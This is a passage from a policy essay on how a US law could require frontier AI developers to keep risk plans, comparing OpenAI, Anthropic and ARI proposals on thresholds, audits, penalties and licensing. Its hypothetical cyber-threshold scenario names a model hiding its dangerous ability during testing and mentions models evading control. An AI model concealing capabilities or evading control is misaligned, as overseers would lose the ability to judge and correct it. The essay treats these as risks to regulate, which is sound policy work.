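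The AI Futures Project estimates that an American rule could probably gain a year at most before China caught up. Gan's common rule adds 51 months, so a purely American version could gain only a fraction of that time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and therefore probably an agreement with China. The carbon models also favor including China, because its participation would remove most of the leakage through competition. By November 2026, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries had no common limit on how fast their companies could develop AI.

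## How a mandatory AI risk plan could be designed

If a law only required AI developers to write and follow their own plans, each developer could choose to plan very little. Lawmakers who want more have to decide which companies to cover, what a plan must contain, how hard a company must try, and who can step in when it falls short. Three proposals for US federal law address many of these choices: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing rules for themselves, while ARI is a policy group that wants stricter ones. Most parts of Article 22 have an equivalent in at least one of the three proposals, though none uses transition plans as its model.

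### Which developers to cover

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also improve models through later training and through data that other models generate, and the rules often don't count the compute this takes. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. OpenAI probably trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a law that applied only to models above that threshold would not have covered it.

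A developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do so: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

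Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Officials could then avoid questions such as whether the compute for a failed training run counts twice when the developer restarts it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-wide thresholds can catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold mostly avoids this because it counts only spending on AI development. A developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one.

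The tests produce different results for three hypothetical companies. The first is a large developer that spends $3 billion a year on research, earns $2 billion, and has such efficient models that none takes more than 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The second is a start-up with no revenue that spends $200 million, including $150 million on one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The third spends $20 million and has found a way to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 operations.

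| Test for a framework duty | Efficient large developer | Start-up with one big run | Small company with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | No | No | No |
| EU: 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates the model |
| ARI: 10^26 operations and $100 million spent on training | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: 10^25 operations, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Yes | No | No |
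| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion research spending | Yes | No | No |

A spending test is the best main rule, because a large developer can't escape it by using better algorithms. It still misses small companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. Anthropic and ARI want the law to move eventually towards a test based on what models can do. But if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. The regulator could avoid this by testing smaller companies' models itself and adding a company to the list of covered companies when it finds such an ability.

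### Translating the four elements of Article 22

| Article 22 | AI risk plan | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for 2030 and every five years after | Capability thresholds, plus dated milestones for security and safety research | Move all model weights off office networks by 30 June, or before a model crosses the cyber threshold if that comes first |
| Ways of cutting emissions, and planned actions | Safeguards, each matched to the route to harm that it blocks | Monitor every AI agent that has network access |
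| Investment and funding | Staff, compute and money for safety | 90 security engineers and 12% of research compute this year |
| Role of the boards | A named officer who can halt work | The chief risk officer can stop any training run, and only the full board can overrule this, in writing |

ARI would have developers state thresholds in terms of a model's behaviour or test results. Every framework would have to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Regulators could add to this list but not shorten it. This would prevent developers from leaving out a major risk the way TotalEnergies did.

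None of the three blueprints requires dated milestones for safeguards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which each developer would set limits on measured capability and promise not to pass one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki's main measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI now publishes. Kaplan points out that perplexity does not reflect the second stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

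The funding element is probably the most useful one to borrow from climate plans, and the blueprints largely leave it out. ARI comes closest, with confidential quarterly filings on how much compute a developer devotes to autonomous AI work in each research category, including safety. If a plan promised 90 security engineers by December, an inspector could ask in June how many the company had hired. The law would need to define safety spending, or a company could count ordinary product testing toward it.

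Anthropic and ARI would both require developers to name an officer responsible for the framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. None of these proposals explicitly gives the officer authority to halt development or release, though ARI would require each framework to set out the conditions for doing so. Without that authority the officer could only advise, so the plan should give the officer both responsibility and authority, and name a deputy.

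The plan also has to cover models before release. ARI counts a developer's own use of a model as deployment, and Anthropic would include internal models in its public risk reports if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. OpenAI's June blueprint would have the government evaluate models before public release and would limit incident reports to deployed models. Neither of OpenAI's proposed rules would have covered the Hugging Face break-in a month later, which happened during a test. OpenAI has since called for safety documents before frontier training runs continue, and the duty to have a plan should start at the same point.

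### Results where inspectors can check, effort elsewhere

An AI risk plan should combine obligations of result with obligations of means. Installing a security control, running a test before a deadline and reporting an incident should be obligations of result, because an inspector can establish whether the developer did them. A developer that missed a test would then have to prove a narrow excuse, such as a power failure at the data centre. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never evade control, so preventing that should be an obligation of means.

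A developer could meet an obligation of result by running a weak test on time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The law can make running the test an obligation of result, but whether the test was good enough has to fall under the obligation of means.

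ARI suggests measuring that effort against standards the regulator sets by its own judgement, rather than against the average of what companies already do. The regulator could raise these standards for everyone once one developer had shown that a stronger measure works. This answers ClientEarth's objection to letting companies defend themselves by pointing to equally careless competitors.

### Who sets acceptable risk

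The three blueprints disagree most about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under ARI's blueprint, the government sets minimum standards with advice from developers. Under OpenAI's, CAISI, a federal centre for testing AI, evaluates the most capable models and recommends safeguards, but the developer decides whether to release. Under one option in Anthropic's, an agency could act if a risk assessment or an outside evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on its own view of the risk, so evaluators would largely decide what is acceptable.

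ARI's answer is the most defensible, because the public bears most of the risk and can hold a government to account. The regulator could start by setting minimum safeguards for each level of model ability, because nobody can yet calculate the probability of catastrophe reliably enough to set a maximum. For a model that can attack well-protected networks, the regulator might require security that hired attackers have failed to defeat, monitoring of all internal use, and access only for vetted customers.

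ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower the standard from one cycle to the next. It could relax technical rules as long as the public's safety margin didn't shrink. This is meant to prevent the backsliding seen in voluntary frameworks, but measuring that margin requires a unit of risk, which AI lacks. Officials might therefore keep a useless check because they couldn't prove that dropping it was harmless. Requiring the regulator to publish evidence for any relaxation would give most of the protection, with less risk of keeping useless checks.

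### Updates by date and by event

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows how quickly a plan's forecast can go wrong. OpenAI's measure of prediction error on a fixed set of its code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a developer had set a limit 0.05 below its best model's error at the start of 2026, it would have had about 27 months to prepare on the old trend and four on the new one.

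ARI adapts the reporting rules for American listed companies. Developers would report every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research, and again within four business days of a material change. Anthropic proposes public risk reports every six months, plus a new document whenever a developer releases a materially more capable model or weakens its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require the extra disclosure for any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, so a developer couldn't avoid an update by calling a new model a minor version of an old one.

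The law could require companies to revise their plans annually for slow work such as building secure data centres, report progress figures quarterly, and make a filing within four business days when early evidence suggests that a model may cross a threshold.

### Regulators, auditors and safety cases

Under ARI's proposal, the government would always judge whether a developer's plan is good enough, but accredited private auditors could eventually help check whether the developer follows it. At the start, the government would do all the checking, partly through a standing team like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks.

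Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least difficulty. ARI proposes to pass the fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, and rotate auditors. In the final phase of its proposal, each developer would have one auditor it chooses and one the government assigns. Anthropic similarly proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

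An audit also needs a deadline and consequences for inadequate safeguards. Stan notes that the White House Accord sets no deadline for the companies' auditors to finish. Bullock notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but that it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate.

A safety case would require the developer to argue that its model is safe, while a reviewer looks for weaknesses in the argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that current safety cases for frontier AI typically rest on the model's inability to do something dangerous. That argument fails once a model crosses the threshold for dangerous capability, which is when the regulator most needs a safety case. The developer must then show that its safeguards work against people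 trying to defeat them, which is much harder.

Reviewers would need the confidential version of the plan. Anthropic would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and let them publish their disagreements, including over whether the redactions were justified. It also sets a demanding standard for the public version, which should let readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with all of the developer's information. OpenAI has voluntarily begun something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside groups work on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

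### Penalties

The regulator should be able to order a developer to revise a weak plan, as the Paris court did with TotalEnergies, without first proving fault. For missed tests and false statements, Anthropic proposes fines that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. It also lists bans on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation.

In an emergency, ARI would let senior officials immediately halt the development or use of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of imminent severe harm. ARI would also protect developers from being penalized solely for a truthful disclosure, so they have less reason to hide problems.

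### A model that crosses the cyber threshold four months early

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion files its plan in January 2027. The developer expects a model to cross its cyber threshold in November, so it promises to finish half of its security work by May and the rest by the end of October. The threshold resembles the "Critical" level in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which a model reaches when it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In early July, a partly trained model crosses the threshold.

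| Week | What the plan requires | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model breaks into a hardened practice network in three of ten attempts. The plan counts one success as a crossing, so the risk officer halts training and internal use and notifies the regulator within four business days. | The model hides its ability, or managers call the result preliminary and don't report it. |
| 2 | An outside evaluator repeats the test. | No qualified evaluator is free. |
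| 3 | The company files a revised plan that moves the October deadline to mid-September and reassigns 60 engineers. | The dates change on paper, but the equipment takes months to arrive. |
| 4–10 | The company finishes the security work. Only a small team uses the model, on an isolated network. | A competitor releases a similar model and the board overrules the officer. |
| 11 | Hired attackers try to steal the weights and get in through an old server. | They test only the systems that the company has listed for them. |
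| 12–14 | The company fixes the server and submits a safety case. The regulator compares it with the minimum safeguards. | The regulator runs out of time or can't judge the argument. |
| 15 | Vetted security teams get access, and the company monitors how they use it. | An attacker gets past the safeguards with a method that nobody tested. |

The dated milestones required half of the security to be in place by May, so the company can finish in ten weeks. Under an ordinary conditional commitment, it might have had nothing ready in July.

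The plan works only if the officer acts in week 1, when the evidence is likely to be ambiguous. In the real case, OpenAI wrote on 18 August 2026 that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and confirmed on 1 September that it did. A duty that began only with confirmation would have started at least two weeks late.

The blueprints lead to opposite results in weeks 12–14. OpenAI's would let a developer release its model without penalty if the government missed its evaluation deadline. This protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it also gives them a reason to want the agency understaffed. ARI's would halt further development or deployment while anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, so a slow regulator could block a safe model for months. A reasonable compromise would apply OpenAI's rule to most models but require a decision, with one short extension allowed,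 for any model above a threshold.

Without the duty, the company might have released the model in week 4. If each week of delay costs $100 million in profit, the 11-week delay costs $1.1 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, a fine would have to exceed $2.2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion, and California's would be $1 million per violation. A ban on release works better than either fine because it removes the profit from releasing early.

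### Paper compliance and capture

Developers may produce documents that satisfy the law and change nothing. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law with a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks, but that might only produce longer documents. Requiring installed controls and completed tests would work better, because an inspector can check them without relying on the document. American factories that were required to plan found cheap improvements, but there is little sign that planning alone leads to expensive ones. A law that requires AI risk plans therefore needs to require safeguards too.

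Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, is harder to address. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. ARI's limits on staff moving between the regulator and the developers would help, as would its rule that the system ends after nine years unless Congress renews it. But an expiry date also gives developers a set date to lobby for repeal, and Article 22 shows that such lobbying can succeed.

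### Freezing immature methods

If lawmakers wrote today's tests into a statute, developers might keep running them long after the tests stopped being informative. This is a good argument against putting detailed rules in the statute, but a much weaker one against a duty whose standards a regulator revises on a fixed cycle.

The order in which the duties start also matters. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for presenting obligations as a list when they are really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. An auditor can't judge whether a test is adequate before anyone has agreed what an adequate test is. Lawmakers could start with security controls, incident reports, named officers and spending figures, none of which needs new science. Judgements about whether safeguards are adequate could follow as the regulator hired experts and methods improved. The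 drawback is that the law would be weakest in its first years, when some developers expect very dangerous models.

### Licensing as an alternative

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, and says that access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe nuclear regulation as the strictest form of this approach, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

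Licensing puts the burden of delay on the developer, which can't earn anything until it has satisfied the regulator. But officials would have to decide whether to approve models before they had reliable standards for doing so. They might refuse safe models, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence.

The US government has already come close to licensing without a statute. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes, and that the company got no due process.

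A plan duty with mandatory holds is a limited form of licensing. Most models would need no permission, but a developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to wait until the model's safeguards met the minimum. Reviewing plans and test results would also give officials the experience needed to run a full licensing system later. If dangerous models became common before then, the case for licensing all frontier training would be much stronger.

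### Liability as an alternative

An advantage of making developers pay for the harm they cause is that officials don't have to know which safeguards work. The developer has the best information and an incentive to use it. But this incentive does not extend to catastrophic damage beyond what the company is worth, and a court can award compensation only after the harm has happened. Victims would also struggle to prove which model had helped an attacker.

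Liability works better as a supplement. OpenAI opposes blanket safe harbours, which would protect developers that comply with the law from lawsuits, and Anthropic and ARI would give developers no immunity for complying. A plan could also help a court decide whether a developer had been careless, because it would record what the developer knew and had promised to do.

That usefulness creates a problem the blueprints don't resolve. ARI's protection for truthful disclosures shields companies from the regulator's penalties, but a claimant might still obtain a confidential filing through a lawsuit and use it against them. Developers' lawyers would then recommend vague filings. Lawmakers could bar claimants from using the filings themselves as evidence but let them prove the same facts from emails, test logs and witnesses. Some claimants would lose cases they would otherwise have won, but the regulator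 would get more candid reports while there was still time to prevent the harm.
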